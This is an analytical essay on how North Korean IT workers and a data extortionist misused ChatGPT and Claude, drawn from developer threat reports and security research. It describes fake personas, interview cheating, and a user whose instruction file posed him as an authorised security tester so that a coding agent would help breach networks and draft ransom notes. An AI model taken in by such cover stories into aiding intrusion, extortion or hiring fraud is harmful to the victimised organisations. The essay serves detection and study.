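# Fraud disguised as ordinary work with AI assistants: remote IT worker schemes and AI-run data extortion

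## North Korean IT workers, data extortion and the reports that describe them

Offenders have used commercial AI models in remote IT worker schemes and data extortion, for what looks like ordinary paid work. In a remote IT worker scheme, programmers who answer to the North Korean state take jobs at foreign companies under false names, and their pay goes to North Korea in breach of sanctions. In data extortion, a criminal steals an organisation's data and demands money not to publish or sell it. Both crimes existed before offenders used AI, but in 2025 two AI developers described offenders who had used a model in nearly every stage. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) that it had banned dozens of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote job applications for invented people and then apparently did the jobs. Anthropic described a similar job scheme in its *Threat Intelligence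 Report* (2025), as well as a thief who posed as a hired security tester and had the company's model, Claude, help break into networks and write the ransom notes.

### Why North Korea sells programming abroad

UN sanctions have cut off much of North Korea's foreign income, and the government has relied on IT workers to replace it, according to *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (DPRK is short for the country's official name). In 2017 the UN Security Council forbade member states to let North Koreans earn income on their territory and gave them until 2019 to send home those already there. Many countries did not comply. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments, estimates in *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) that between 35,600 and 101,280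 North Korean labourers still work abroad, most of them in China.

A programmer can work remotely, which makes him harder for inspectors to find than a building worker, who has to be on site. Hindustan Times' *A Defector Explains the Remote-Work Scam Helping North Korea Pay for Nukes* describes how Anton Koh, a former IT worker who has since defected to South Korea, appeared in a Californian company's staff directory with a network address in the American Midwest while he lived in a state-run dormitory in China. IT work also pays far better. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) cites the monitoring team's estimate that a typical IT worker earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month. The team estimates that the average North Korean labourer in Russia earns about $7,500 a year, so the better-paid programmers earn more in a month than he does in a year.

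North Korean IT workers often give employers a third party's bank details, and the account holder keeps a fee and forwards the rest abroad, according to *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint government warning on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Other workers ask for cryptocurrency, or have someone convert the money later. *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, a U.S. Treasury press release of March 2026, names a company director in Vietnam who converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over roughly two years, including IT workers' earnings. The money then moves up through state organisations. The security firm DTEX traced $1.97 million in payments between December 2025 and February 2026 through a North Korean defence company already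 under sanctions, according to SC Media's *North Korea's IT worker scheme funds Russia's war effort, report finds* (2026).

It is uncertain how much the IT worker schemes earn. The U.S. Treasury puts their 2024 revenue at nearly $800 million. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) gave a range of $350 million to $800 million for the same year in its October 2025 report, according to IBTimes UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024*. The evidence supports an estimate of about "hundreds of millions of dollars a year" and little more precision than that. MSMT's newer figure, $450 million to $800 million for 2025, covers overseas labourers generally and does not update the IT worker estimate. The sources also disagree on the state's share. MSMT says the government confiscates 80 to 90% of what its overseas labourers earn, while IBTimes UK reports that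 about half of the IT workers' earnings go back to Pyongyang.

The scheme depends on people outside North Korea. A facilitator lends an identity, takes delivery of equipment or moves money for the workers. Some facilitators run a laptop farm. The employer posts a company laptop to what it believes is its new employee's home, and the facilitator plugs it in and keeps it running so that the real worker can control it from another country while it appears to be where the employer sent it. Koh told his interviewer that he used to message dozens of Americans a day with offers of this kind of arrangement. The false applicant is called a persona and has a name, work history, online profiles and documents. Prosecutors have mainly pursued the facilitators within their reach. Most recently, in October 2026, the US Department of Justice charged 14 people and seized 187 devices (Reddy, 2026, *US announces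 sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*).

### Taking data instead of locking it

Most people know digital extortion as ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files so that the criminal can sell the key needed to open them. Anthropic describes a seller of such programs, apparently based in Britain, who offered them for $400 to $1,200. His software also destroyed the backups that the victim's computers had made, because a victim who can restore the files has no need to pay.

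In data extortion, a criminal copies the victim's files and threatens to publish or sell them. This requires no encryption and leaves the originals intact, so the victim's systems may keep working throughout. Backups don't help because they can't make the stolen files secret again. Paying also gets the victim less than paying for a decryption key, because the victim can see whether a key works but nobody can check whether the criminal has kept a copy. Some criminals both encrypt the files and threaten to leak them.

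Auditors and system administrators routinely copy, sort and summarise records. An onlooker who sees only those steps of a data extortion scheme therefore has much less reason to suspect a crime than one who sees an attacker encrypt someone else's files and wipe their backups.

The same person sometimes commits both crimes. A North Korean worker hired on a false résumé already has the access that an outside thief must break in to get. According to TechRadar's *FBI claims North Korean workers are hacking the US companies*, the FBI has warned that some of these workers steal source code and use it to extort the companies that hired them.

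### Chatbots, coding agents and instruction files

The suspected IT workers mostly used AI models as chatbots. A user types a message and the model returns text. The user then does everything else, such as pasting a cover letter into an application form or a corrected function into the employer's code.

A coding agent is an AI model that can run commands, edit files and work through many steps towards a goal, using the result of each step to choose the next. The extortionist used Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Programmers use such tools to save themselves typing and searching, and the same abilities can help an intruder work through someone else's network.

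An agent of this kind usually starts each session by reading an instruction file, a text file of standing guidance from the user. A programmer might use it to record how a project is organised, which tests to run and which habits from the last session to avoid. The extortionist used his to describe his methods and to give a cover story that made the work seem legitimate. According to Anthropic, he posed as a security tester working under official support contracts.

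### The reports, and what their writers can see

Nearly everything public about how these offenders used AI comes from threat-intelligence reports. In a publication of this sort a company describes misuse that its own investigators found on its own service, and what it did about it. The main ones are:

- February, May and October 2024: OpenAI's first reports, on state-affiliated hackers and covert influence operations.
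- February 2025: OpenAI describes its first case of deceptive job-seeking, with methods that match public accounts of the North Korean scheme.
- June 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) returns to the job schemes and distinguishes a core group from contractors who seem to have worked for it.
- August 2025: Anthropic publishes both a North Korean job scheme and the extortion campaign, which it labels GTG-2002. (GTG numbers are Anthropic's internal names for groups or persons it has caught misusing its models.)
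- October 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers malware, scams and influence operations, and discusses requests that could be innocent or criminal.
- February 2026: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) deals with scams and influence operations and has no IT worker case.
- June 2026: OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes an influence operation behind invented American personas.
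- September 2026: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes newer gangs that steal data and threaten to leak it. Anthropic had also reported in March and November 2025.

An AI developer has the user's prompts, the model's outputs and account details such as the email address, the network addresses used to connect and the hours of activity. Some of these details serve as indicators, which are technical traces that tie an account to a known operation. In one case from October 2025, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords).

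OpenAI argues that AI developers are unusually well placed to observe these operations. An email provider sees the emails and a social network the posts, but an offender may use the same chatbot for code, letters and translations, so its developer sees several stages of one operation. OpenAI remarks that the suspected workers in the job schemes, for example, probably used AI at every step to save effort, and that doing so exposed each step.

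AI developers have a broad view, but with a chatbot they see only the conversations, not the employer's hiring files or payroll. OpenAI could not determine the suspected workers' locations or nationalities, and the workers used software that hides a user's location. It also could not tell how well the schemes succeeded. Anthropic cites public reporting for its claim that such workers hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies, and the FBI for how much money they make. In the 2026 scam cases, OpenAI says its main evidence of the harm is what the scammers typed, which it could not verify.

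A coding agent narrows this gap somewhat. The agent needs the result of each command to continue, so its exchanges with the model can include information from the victim's network and files. Anthropic could therefore describe what kinds of records the extortionist took and how much he demanded. But it wrote that he had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations, and it did not say whether anyone paid.

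The sample prompts and ransom notes that Anthropic published in August 2025 are simulations written to resemble the originals, so outsiders cannot check the company's interpretation against the real messages. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common different kinds of misuse are. Both companies are also writing about their own products and have an interest in appearing vigilant.

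In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) thought such reports would offer only a "brief window", because by the following year offenders would run models on their own machines, where developers couldn't monitor them. He looks half right so far. OpenAI found a Chinese influence operation that used locally run models, but Anthropic was still catching serious offenders on its own service in August 2026.

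### Identity, authorisation and the use of the result

Most of the individual tasks in these cases are ones that honest people do for pay, such as building web pages or looking for ways into networks to test their security. By Anthropic's count, about four fifths of the suspected workers' use of Claude was consistent with holding down a job. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that may be innocuous or abusive depending on their context. For such requests, evidence of a crime has to come from something other than the task itself.

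Work can be fraudulent because of who does it. A North Korean worker may deliver perfectly good code to an American employer, and the employer may be pleased with it. But the employer agreed to hire somebody else, which makes the arrangement a fraud, and the money goes to a government the employer may not lawfully pay, which breaches sanctions. Neither the fraud nor the breach is visible in the code, so finding them requires examining the identity documents, the location of the laptop or the name on the bank account.

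An AI model cannot easily tell whether a security test is authorised. Companies pay testers to attack their systems, and a competent tester takes many of the same steps as a criminal. Unlike the criminal, the tester has the owner's permission, but the model is not a party to that agreement. A claim in an instruction file that a contract exists is weak evidence, because a criminal could write it just as easily. The client could confirm the contract by phone, but the model has no way to call them.

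Sometimes a worker is who he says he is and has permission to do the task, but uses the result to commit a crime. An employee may be allowed to download his company's source code, for example, and then threaten to release it unless the company pays him. The download was a step in the extortion, though it looked like any other at the time. A summary of an organisation's finances can help a board set a budget, but it can also help a thief decide how large a ransom to demand. In such cases, evidence of the crime may not exist yet when the model does the work.

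Real cases mix these elements. The suspected IT workers used false identities, and some also misused what they had taken from their employers. The extortionist lacked authorisation from the start, used the stolen data criminally, and invented a professional identity to disguise both. The three are still worth separating because different people hold the evidence for each: the employer or bank for identity, the systems' owner for authorisation, and often only the victim for the use of the result.

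The AI developer, meanwhile, has to decide using the information it has. Offenders are presumably a very small share of the people who ask a chatbot for help with code or a job application (this share is called the base rate), so a rule that flagged all such requests would mostly produce false positives, legitimate users wrongly marked as offenders. OpenAI says that for this reason it looks at patterns of behaviour across an account instead of single exchanges. A few requests are much less ambiguous. Some of the suspected workers asked ChatGPT for excuses to give colleagues for avoiding video calls and for logging in from countries they were not supposed to be in, and the extortionist asked for ransom notes.

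## Using AI to build a false applicant and pass the interview

A false applicant needs a background that holds up under a recruiter's questions. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI described users who had ChatGPT write most of that background, in the form of CVs, online profiles and cover letters for invented job seekers. It also invented people to vouch for them. Once interviews began, the users apparently also asked ChatGPT for answers. In June 2025, OpenAI described further campaigns in which users tried to automate the writing.

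OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. In February it said their methods were consistent with those that Microsoft and Google had attributed to an IT worker scheme "potentially connected to North Korea", and it made a similarly limited claim in June. In August 2025, by contrast, Anthropic called its users North Korean operatives without qualification. It said it had found their accounts through public reporting and information from other organisations, but it published little evidence that an outsider could use to check the attribution.

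### Inventing the person

The operator (the person behind a persona) has to choose the persona's name and home location. Anthropic published several simulated examples of the prompts it saw. In one, the operator asks which country the name Isabella Martinez belongs to and which country the University of Technology Sydney is in. In others, the operator asks for an example of a home location in the Greater Sydney area and an example of an Australian phone number. Anthropic did not publish Claude's replies, but the questions are easy, and the model would presumably return a suburb and a number in the right format. According to Anthropic, operators also had Claude invent careers and past projects, and used it to look up cultural references that would make a persona seem authentic.

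Honest people ask for invented details too. A programmer testing a sign-up form needs made-up names, addresses and phone numbers, and a novelist may want to know whether a surname suits a character from Sydney.

A user's questions are more revealing when they concern details he has presented as his own. Both honest and false applicants ask for help with a CV, so that request does little to separate them. But an honest applicant remembers where he studied, while an operator has only his notes on the persona. A clue is strong when false applicants produce it far more often than honest ones do, even if most false applicants never produce it. To take invented figures, if one false applicant in twenty asks which country his own university is in, and only one honest applicant in ten thousand does, the question is 500 times as common among the false ones.

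Anthropic's examples don't quite reach that standard, because nobody in them says "I am Isabella Martinez". A recruiter with her CV in front of him could type the same prompts. Another simulated prompt comes closer, with the user asking whether the University of Manchester has computer science. Near it, Anthropic printed a CV entry for a master's degree in software engineering from Manchester. A graduate of that course would hardly need to ask, but a careers adviser checking a client's CV might, and so might someone thinking of applying there. Because the prompts are simulated, they can't show whether one user typed both the question and the CV entry.

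Odd questions about a biography can have innocent explanations even when the biography is clearly the user's own. People ask chatbots things they already know, to see whether the answer is right. Somebody who has just moved to Australia may not know how Australians write a phone number, or whether to put the suburb or the city on a CV. One odd question is therefore a reason to look at the rest of the account, but I expect several in a row about the same supposed life would be much harder to explain.

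An operator has reason to look up his supposed home town, because interviewers may ask about it. In Help Net Security's *How to spot a North Korean fake in a job interview* (2026), Adrian Cheek of the security firm Flare advises interviewers to ask about local landmarks or the day's weather, and to watch for long pauses before answers any local would know.

### CVs, profiles and invented referees

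After settling on a name and home town, the operator asks the model for a work history. OpenAI says the users in its February case often gave their personas American addresses and jobs at prominent companies. The model returned ordinary CVs and cover letters. Honest job seekers often ask for the same documents, and a chatbot that has only what the user typed can't distinguish a real job at a well-known company from an invented one.

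One of Anthropic's simulated prompts asks for a short account of the user's background at a particular company, matched to the requirements of a job. The account should mention fast-moving startups and dealing with clients, and it should use simple English words without "AI terms and verbs". Honest applicants have good reasons to give that last instruction. Many worry that a recruiter will throw away a letter that sounds machine-written, and people who speak English as a second language may want sentences they can repeat comfortably in an interview. A rule that treated the instruction as a sign of hiding something would mainly catch applicants like these, and so would a rule that treated the spelling mistakes in several of the simulated prompts as suspicious.

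Invented referees are harder to explain innocently. In February OpenAI found users creating what it calls "support" personas, who gave references for the false applicants and recommended them for openings. An honest applicant may draft a reference for a busy former manager to sign, but he has no need to invent the manager. GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, found a similar arrangement when it investigated North Korean accounts on its service. Operators had their personas exchange reviews and testimonials so that each looked more established. Asking a model to create both an applicant and a former colleague to praise him is considerably stronger evidence of fraud than asking for a CV. The user could still be writing a training exercise for recruiters, though that seems a much less common reason.

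OpenAI also saw users writing social media posts to recruit real people, including people who would lend their identities to help applicants pass background checks. The posts apparently aimed to draw Americans into the scheme without their knowing what it was. On its own, such a post may look like an ordinary advertisement for easy work from home.

### Tailoring applications by the thousand

To tailor an application, the operator gives the model a job advertisement and a persona's history, and the model returns a version of the CV that emphasises the advertised requirements. Careers advisers tell honest applicants to tailor their CVs in the same way. One of Anthropic's simulated prompts, from an even earlier stage, is a request for the distribution of fully remote programming jobs across the American states by programming language. An honest programmer who wants to work from home might want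 the same information.

Between February and June 2025, according to OpenAI, users went from writing CVs one at a time to trying to produce them in bulk. Its June report describes looping scripts that combined job descriptions with skill templates and persona profiles. The model returned work histories, educational backgrounds and references that were consistent with each other. The same users asked about building tools to track their applications. An honest applicant might also automate the process, but the applications would all describe the same career.

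Figures that investigators published a year later help explain why operators automate. *Experts uncover another massive North Korean fake IT worker scam network* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a cell of 22 people that the security firm Nisos uncovered. They sent 166,893 applications, which led to more than 21,645 interviews and 76 job offers, or about 2,200 applications and 285 interviews for every offer. At those odds, an operator gains a lot from anything that reduces the work of each application. The figures don't show how much AI improved the odds, because nobody has published the same count for a comparable cell that worked without it.

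OpenAI also reported changes other than automation in June. The core group of operators had ChatGPT write text that resembled job postings, aimed at recruiting contractors in different parts of the world. The possible contractors used ChatGPT to complete application tasks and to write what looked like messages to the core group about their pay and the personas they were applying under. Some indicators suggested that people in Africa were posing as the applicants. OpenAI was right to hedge all of this, because it was inferring an employment relationship from drafts. But a message to a boss about which false identity to use in a job application is close to an admission, and it is far more revealing than the applications.

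OpenAI had already reported in February that AI was being used to help with interviews and with the work that followed. Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* overstated how much had changed by June, because it described the February findings as covering only the use of AI to build fake identities.

### Interviews and coding tests

Anthropic classified 10% of the activity it examined as interview preparation. Operators held mock interviews with Claude and had it write answers for them to practise. One simulated prompt asks for a hard situation and how to handle it, which is a standard interview question, and the model would return a short story about a problem at work. Honest applicants ask for help with the same question. Ideally they supply the incident and want help telling it, but honest people embellish their stories too, which narrows the difference.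 In another simulated prompt, the user pastes in a message from a client seeking developers with experience of a particular cryptocurrency system and asks how to reply, as freelancers presumably do every day.

Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* describes internal slide decks that advise workers on how to land a job, so operators don't depend on chatbots for coaching. A chatbot can add practice on demand, with answers that fit the persona and vacancy.

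AI can also help during the interview. OpenAI reported in June that users had uploaded CVs and asked the model to use them to complete coding assignments and answer application and live interview questions. The model returned working code for the test, or a spoken-style answer that matched the CV.

*PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, by the security firm Recorded Future, shows the same practice in much more detail. PurpleDelta is the firm's name for North Korean IT workers. Recorded Future studied several groups of operators, probably based in China, and found that one group had recorded its own video calls. Software transcribed the interviewer's questions, and the operator pasted them into ChatGPT and repeated the answer, often word for word and sometimes even when it was wrong. Recorded Future takes this as a sign of poor English, a lack of expertise, or both. The recordings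 are valuable because they show how the operator used ChatGPT's answers during the interview, which OpenAI could not see.

A conversation of this kind looks much like practice, because honest applicants also paste in likely questions one by one and ask for good answers. If the questions arrive at the pace of a conversation and contain the stumbles of transcribed speech, the interview is probably live. But some people cheat while applying under their real names, and some employers allow AI in coding tests. Live help is decent evidence that an applicant is misleading the employer about his ability, but weak evidence that he is using a false name.

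By 2026 investigators knew more about how applicants presented their faces than their voices. GitLab found a team that had created at least 135 false identities by September 2024, using a face-swapping service that combined photographs of different people into new portraits for fake passports. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*, from September 2026, describes findings by the security firm Huntress that some applicants used pre-recorded or AI-generated video on calls, while another stole an identity and appeared with his own face. This can work if the operator alters the identity document to match his face, and GitLab found one who had edited his own photograph into stolen American identity papers. The joint government alert on the website of the FBI's IC3 reports that workers increasingly use other people as stand-ins at interviews, which requires no AI. The evidence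 on voices is thin. OpenAI did not observe the users in its February case using its speech-to-speech tools, and the operators in Recorded Future's recordings read the text aloud themselves.

### Many identities behind one account

An honest applicant may describe his career in ten different ways for ten employers, but the schools, past jobs and dates should mostly agree. An operator who runs several personas has to give the model several careers, and if he does so from one account, the contradictions accumulate there. I think these contradictions are the clearest trace that the hiring stage leaves with an AI developer, because they appear even if the operator never asks a careless question, and they increase with every persona he adds.

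Recorded Future counted at least 22 false personas across the groups it studied, and saw one operator managing at least four at once. He and his colleagues sent 60 or more applications a day, sometimes for the same job under several names, and used spreadsheets to record which persona had applied where. They also set up a custom version of ChatGPT for each persona, with instructions to answer interview questions in character and keep the persona's backstory consistent. Many of these assistants were named after a persona. Another custom assistant wrote CVs for a senior programmer with experience at real organisations, tailored to whatever job description the operator supplied.

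GitLab found one operator who had at least 21 personas and kept a separate folder of identity documents, CVs and signatures for each. Okta, which makes login software, linked more than 130 personas to applications at over 5,000 organisations (Salivio, 2026, *Okta warns of North Korean fraud in remote tech hiring*).

An employer sees almost none of this. Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future says in ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’* that the scale is easy to miss "when a company sees only one application". Each application may be perfectly consistent, and a custom assistant helps keep it that way. The AI developer, however, may have all of the personas in one account's history.

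Counting the names in an account would also flag honest users, such as careers advisers, CV-writing businesses, staffing agencies and families who share a login. How the user handles those names is more informative than how many there are. An adviser's clients have their own work histories, so he has no reason to ask the model to invent one. He would not normally give two clients the same history, and he would not attend live interviews posing as each of them. An account that shows several of these habits together is much harder to mistake for a careers office than one that only contains twenty CVs.

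The operators can also spread their personas over several accounts, each of which may look like it belongs to one ordinary job seeker. An investigator then needs evidence that connects the accounts. The security firm Group-IB found that operators reused email accounts, code and portfolio websites across identities. The IC3 alert advises freelance and recruitment platforms to look for accounts that share an identity document or a network address. An AI developer could look for similar overlaps, and for the same invented employer or paragraph of biography under different names. OpenAI says that connecting accounts and patterns of behaviour has sometimes revealed links between activities that had seemed unrelated.

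How well this would work in practice is uncertain. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said how many personas it found in a typical account, so the best evidence for the pattern comes from the operators' own recordings and files. If each contractor in OpenAI's June case used his own account for one persona, only someone who had linked the accounts would see the pattern. Some operators also rely on a few detailed personas rather than many. GitLab describes one such man, probably in central Moscow, who used AI services to turn photographs of himself into professional portraits and got a job with at least one small American agency in 2025. Someone who worked this way with a chatbot would look much like an honest programmer trying hard to find work.

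## Using AI to do the job after being hired

Once hired, the worker has to deliver code to earn money and keep his colleagues satisfied for as long as he can. He uses AI for both. In its February 2025 case, OpenAI described users who appeared to have found jobs and then had ChatGPT write code, troubleshoot and draft messages to coworkers. Anthropic saw operators use Claude for the same tasks and to respond to code reviews, in which a colleague comments on a proposed change before it goes into the company's software.

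### Tickets, code and messages to colleagues

Flare and IBM's X-Force security team reconstructed the workers' routine from material that included their browsing histories. A worker opens a ticket, a short description of a task in the employer's tracking system, and pastes it into Google Translate. He asks ChatGPT how to solve it, translates the answer, searches for whatever is still unclear and submits his code for review. He also translates his colleagues' messages and his own daily update to the team on what he is working on. Google Translate adds each typed character to the page's address, so the researchers could see one worker composing his update letter by letter in English while he checked the Korean version.

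Freelancers go through a shorter version of this cycle. They typically earn $200 to $1,000 per project until the platform suspends their account, then start again under a new name. Full-time jobs are steadier and can lead to access to more systems. Some workers joined web agencies, which also gave them accounts in the systems of the agencies' clients.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) focuses more on the messages. North Korean workers use AI models to translate documents, draft replies and keep a persona's tone consistent across email and chat. One of Microsoft's example prompts is "help me respond to this email", and it acknowledges that many employees use AI this way. Consistency probably matters more to these workers than to honest ones. Flare found that new recruits took over existing profiles, and a colleague might notice if a persona's English suddenly changed.

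### What Anthropic's percentages measure

In Anthropic's breakdown of the operators' activity, 61% was frontend development (building the parts of a website or app that users see), 26% was general programming and scripting, 10% was interview preparation, and 3% was backend development (building the servers and databases behind the site). Separately, Anthropic reported that about 80% of usage was "consistent with active employment".

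It is unclear how the two sets of figures fit together. The three programming categories add up to 90%, so the employment figure should also be about 90% if all the programming was paid work. The ten-point gap may come from coding tests for job applications, or from sample projects meant to make a persona look experienced. Anthropic may also have counted different things for the two figures.

The four categories also add up to 100%, which leaves no separate share for the emails to colleagues, CVs and invented biographies that Anthropic describes in the same report. Anthropic may have left these out of the calculation, counted them in other categories or found too few to register. It goes on to claim that the operators couldn't communicate professionally without Claude, but the table doesn't show how often they asked for that kind of help.

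Anthropic says only that the case involved "a large number of accounts", and doesn't say whether the percentages refer to prompts, conversations or something else. This could make a large difference. Suppose one account sends 910 prompts about frontend code and nine others send ten prompts each about interviews. Frontend work would make up 91% of the prompts, but nine of the ten accounts would belong to people still looking for a job. Programming could easily produce this kind of imbalance, because a programmer may come back with every new error message.

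Anthropic also did not explain how it classified the activity. By contrast, in a later study of cyber misuse, Anthropic wrote that it had analysed 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Without similar details for the IT workers, the percentages are decent evidence that the operators mainly wanted help with programming. They are poor evidence of how many operators had jobs, because someone might write website code for a programming course as well as for an employer.

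The claim about where they worked is even weaker. In its full report, Anthropic relied on public reporting for the link to the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue. In its shorter announcement, it did not cite that reporting and wrote that it had discovered operatives using Claude to get and keep jobs at Fortune 500 companies. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* then presented the Fortune 500 connection as Anthropic's own finding.

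Public reporting was available to cite. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025), from the same month, claimed that nearly every Fortune 500 company had hired a North Korean IT worker. *A Defector Explains the Remote-Work Scam Helping North Korea Pay for Nukes* cites an estimate from Mandiant, Google's security division, that North Koreans had infiltrated hundreds of Fortune 500 companies. Both support the view that the scheme reached large companies, but neither connects any of the accounts Anthropic banned to a job at one.

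### Could the workers manage without AI?

Anthropic's strongest claim is that the operators could not do the jobs they held. In its full report, Anthropic wrote that they did not "appear" able to write code, debug problems or communicate professionally without Claude, but it also called their dependence on Claude complete. Anthropic dropped the hedge in its announcement, describing operators who "cannot otherwise write basic code". Security Boulevard repeated that version without questioning it.

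The published evidence consists mostly of simulated prompts. In some, the user asks how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, how to use Outlook, what a standard database address means, what the symbol ^_^ means, or what someone meant by "we had our first picnic of the season". In another, he pastes in the code for a settings page and asks for an explanation. Anthropic also says operators could not build basic frontend components without step-by-step guidance and needed help with routine debugging.

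Some of this is decent evidence of inexperience. A programmer who doesn't recognise a database address has probably not worked much with databases, which would contradict a CV that claims ten years of database work.

But asking for help doesn't prove that someone can't do the work. Good programmers ask chatbots for things they could work out themselves, because asking is quicker. Someone who has written Java for ten years may never have installed Go. Another of the simulated prompts is about running Kafka, which passes messages between programs, on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. That isn't a beginner's task, and an experienced engineer might well ask about it. The questions about Outlook and the picnic suggest that the user was new to foreign offices and small talk in English, which could be true of a North Korean who programs well.

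A chat history also contains only the work the user brought to the model. If he writes nine functions himself and asks for help with the tenth, Anthropic sees only the tenth. The case also covers many accounts, so the questions about Go and Kubernetes may come from different people.

Anthropic may have better evidence than it published. An investigator who can read months of one user's conversations could check whether the user ever corrects the model, spots a wrong answer or makes a small change without instructions. If the user never does, the case that he depends on the model is much stronger. Anthropic's remark about step-by-step guidance suggests that its investigators saw something like this, but Anthropic did not say how many users the remark applied to.

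Evidence from outside the AI developers suggests the workers were more skilled, at least in the scheme's earlier years. Anton Koh, the defector who worked from a dormitory in China, told his interviewer that the authorities had identified him as a child prodigy and sent him to an elite middle school and a top university. Some clients wanted to see applicants on camera, so he recruited Western programmers to apply in their own names and attend the meetings while he did all the coding and debugging. Koh had gone abroad before Kim Jong Il died in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT came out.

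Koh's story is consistent with Anthropic's account, which accepts that earlier workers had years of training and argues that newer ones no longer need it. Evidence from after chatbots became available is more useful. *Six signs North Korea has agents in your company* (Barnhart, 2025) describes workers who "crushed deadlines" and asked no questions. Barnhart investigates North Korean operations for the security firm DTEX, but this description is the opening line of an opinion piece, and he may have chosen it for effect. DTEX also told CyberScoop that North Koreans had obtained full-time engineering jobs with the highest levels of access to company systems. That access shows how far employers trusted them, which is only indirect evidence of their competence.

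Flare's evidence is the most informative because it includes the work itself, and it doesn't fully support either view. The researchers call the workers skilled and describe their years of selective education. But they also found heavy use of ChatGPT and messages from managers who had to walk a worker through a solution or help him with his branch (a separate copy of the code where a programmer makes changes). Teammates often questioned the quality of the work, some workers received formal performance warnings, and many eventually quit or lost the job.

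These complaints suggest that some workers lacked skills they had claimed. They also count against Anthropic's claim that the operators delivered work that satisfied their employers, which a chat history can't easily show. If AI had fully made up for the missing skills, managers would have had less to complain about. However, a competent programmer who has mostly freelanced alone can still struggle with code branches.

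Flare contradicts Anthropic more directly on English. It found that the workers were generally at least moderately proficient and wrote most of their internal messages in English. They often drafted in English, then translated the draft into Korean to check its meaning. Someone who works this way wants help but can write the first draft himself. Moderate English may not be enough for a delicate email to a manager, so Anthropic could be right that some operators needed a model to sound professional.

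I think the evidence supports heavy reliance on AI and incompetence in some cases, but not the general claim that these workers can't code. The bans could have tested that claim, because a worker who depended on Claude should have started failing at his job when he lost it, unless he could switch to another model. Anthropic did not report what happened to any of the jobs.

### How much AI added to the scheme

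Even a worker who can code may earn more with AI. This gain is called uplift, which Anthropic defined in September 2026 as how much more harm an offender causes with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Anthropic had claimed such gains for the job scheme in August 2025, saying that AI had removed the limit on how many workers North Korea could train and that each operator could now probably hold several jobs at once.

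The workers were already earning a lot without AI, so any estimate of uplift has to take those earnings into account. Flare cites a US government advisory from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, according to which one worker could earn more than $300,000 a year. Koh's managers raised the monthly quota from $5,000 to $8,000 during the pandemic because companies had begun hiring more remote workers. He says better AI tools also helped, but AI doesn't account for all the growth since 2020.

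GitLab found the accounts of a North Korean cell's manager, one of the few sets of records that cover the years before and after chatbots became common. According to a summary of GitLab's findings on longform.social, the cell's eight members, probably based in Beijing, earned more than $1.64 million from freelance web and mobile development between the first quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. That is about $13,700 per member per quarter, if the cell had eight members throughout. Earnings slipped in 2025 but still exceeded $11,000 per member in the third quarter.

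If AI had let each member take on much more work, we would expect earnings to rise, though other things could have pulled them down. Freelance platforms may have suspended more accounts, and clients may have become more careful. Honest freelancers also have chatbots, so the price of a simple website may have fallen for everyone. One cell's earnings aren't enough to separate these causes, but they show that access to better AI did not guarantee higher income.

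The claim about training has a similar problem. In Flare's documents, recruiters looked for programmers with experience in particular technologies, and facilitators turned people down for poor English. If a chatbot could supply both the skill and the English, recruiters would have less reason to be selective. The documents' age may partly explain this, since at least one of the messages Flare found dates from July 2023, when models were much weaker. Applicants also have to speak in interviews, where a chatbot's fluent writing is of limited help.

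Workers can also make up for a lack of skill without AI. Those who win a project they can't complete sometimes hire another programmer to do it. If a cell can pay that programmer out of its fee, not every member needs to be competent. One task list that Flare found contains a note that "the dev" is working on a client's job.

Anthropic's claim that AI helps these workers work faster is easier to believe than its claim that AI has allowed North Korea to employ people who previously couldn't have done the work. The browsing histories show workers using ChatGPT on ticket after ticket, which they would be unlikely to keep doing if it didn't help. Settling the second claim would require comparing new recruits' abilities and earnings with those of earlier ones, and nobody has published such a comparison.

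### The same bug fix under two names

Suppose the total on an online shop's checkout page stays the same when a customer removes an item from the basket. The shop gives the problem to a contractor, who pastes the relevant code into a chatbot and asks why the total doesn't change.

The model traces the fault to code that calculates the total once, when the page opens, and then stores it, so removing an item changes the list but not the total. It supplies a few lines of code that recalculate the total from the list whenever the list changes. During review, a colleague asks what happens when the basket is empty. The contractor takes that question to the model too and adds a test that checks for a total of zero. The shop accepts the change, which fixes the fault.

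Now suppose the contractor is an honest programmer in Ohio, working under her own name. The shop has a contract with her and pays $6,000 for the month's work into her bank account. She might have fixed the fault without help, but the chatbot saved her twenty minutes.

In the second version, the contractor is a North Korean in China, and the shop believes it has hired a man in Ohio. He has the same ticket and asks the model the same question. The model may word its answer a little differently, as it might if the honest contractor asked twice, but the repair is the same. The shop's customers see the right total in both cases, and a reviewer who read every line of the code would find nothing wrong.

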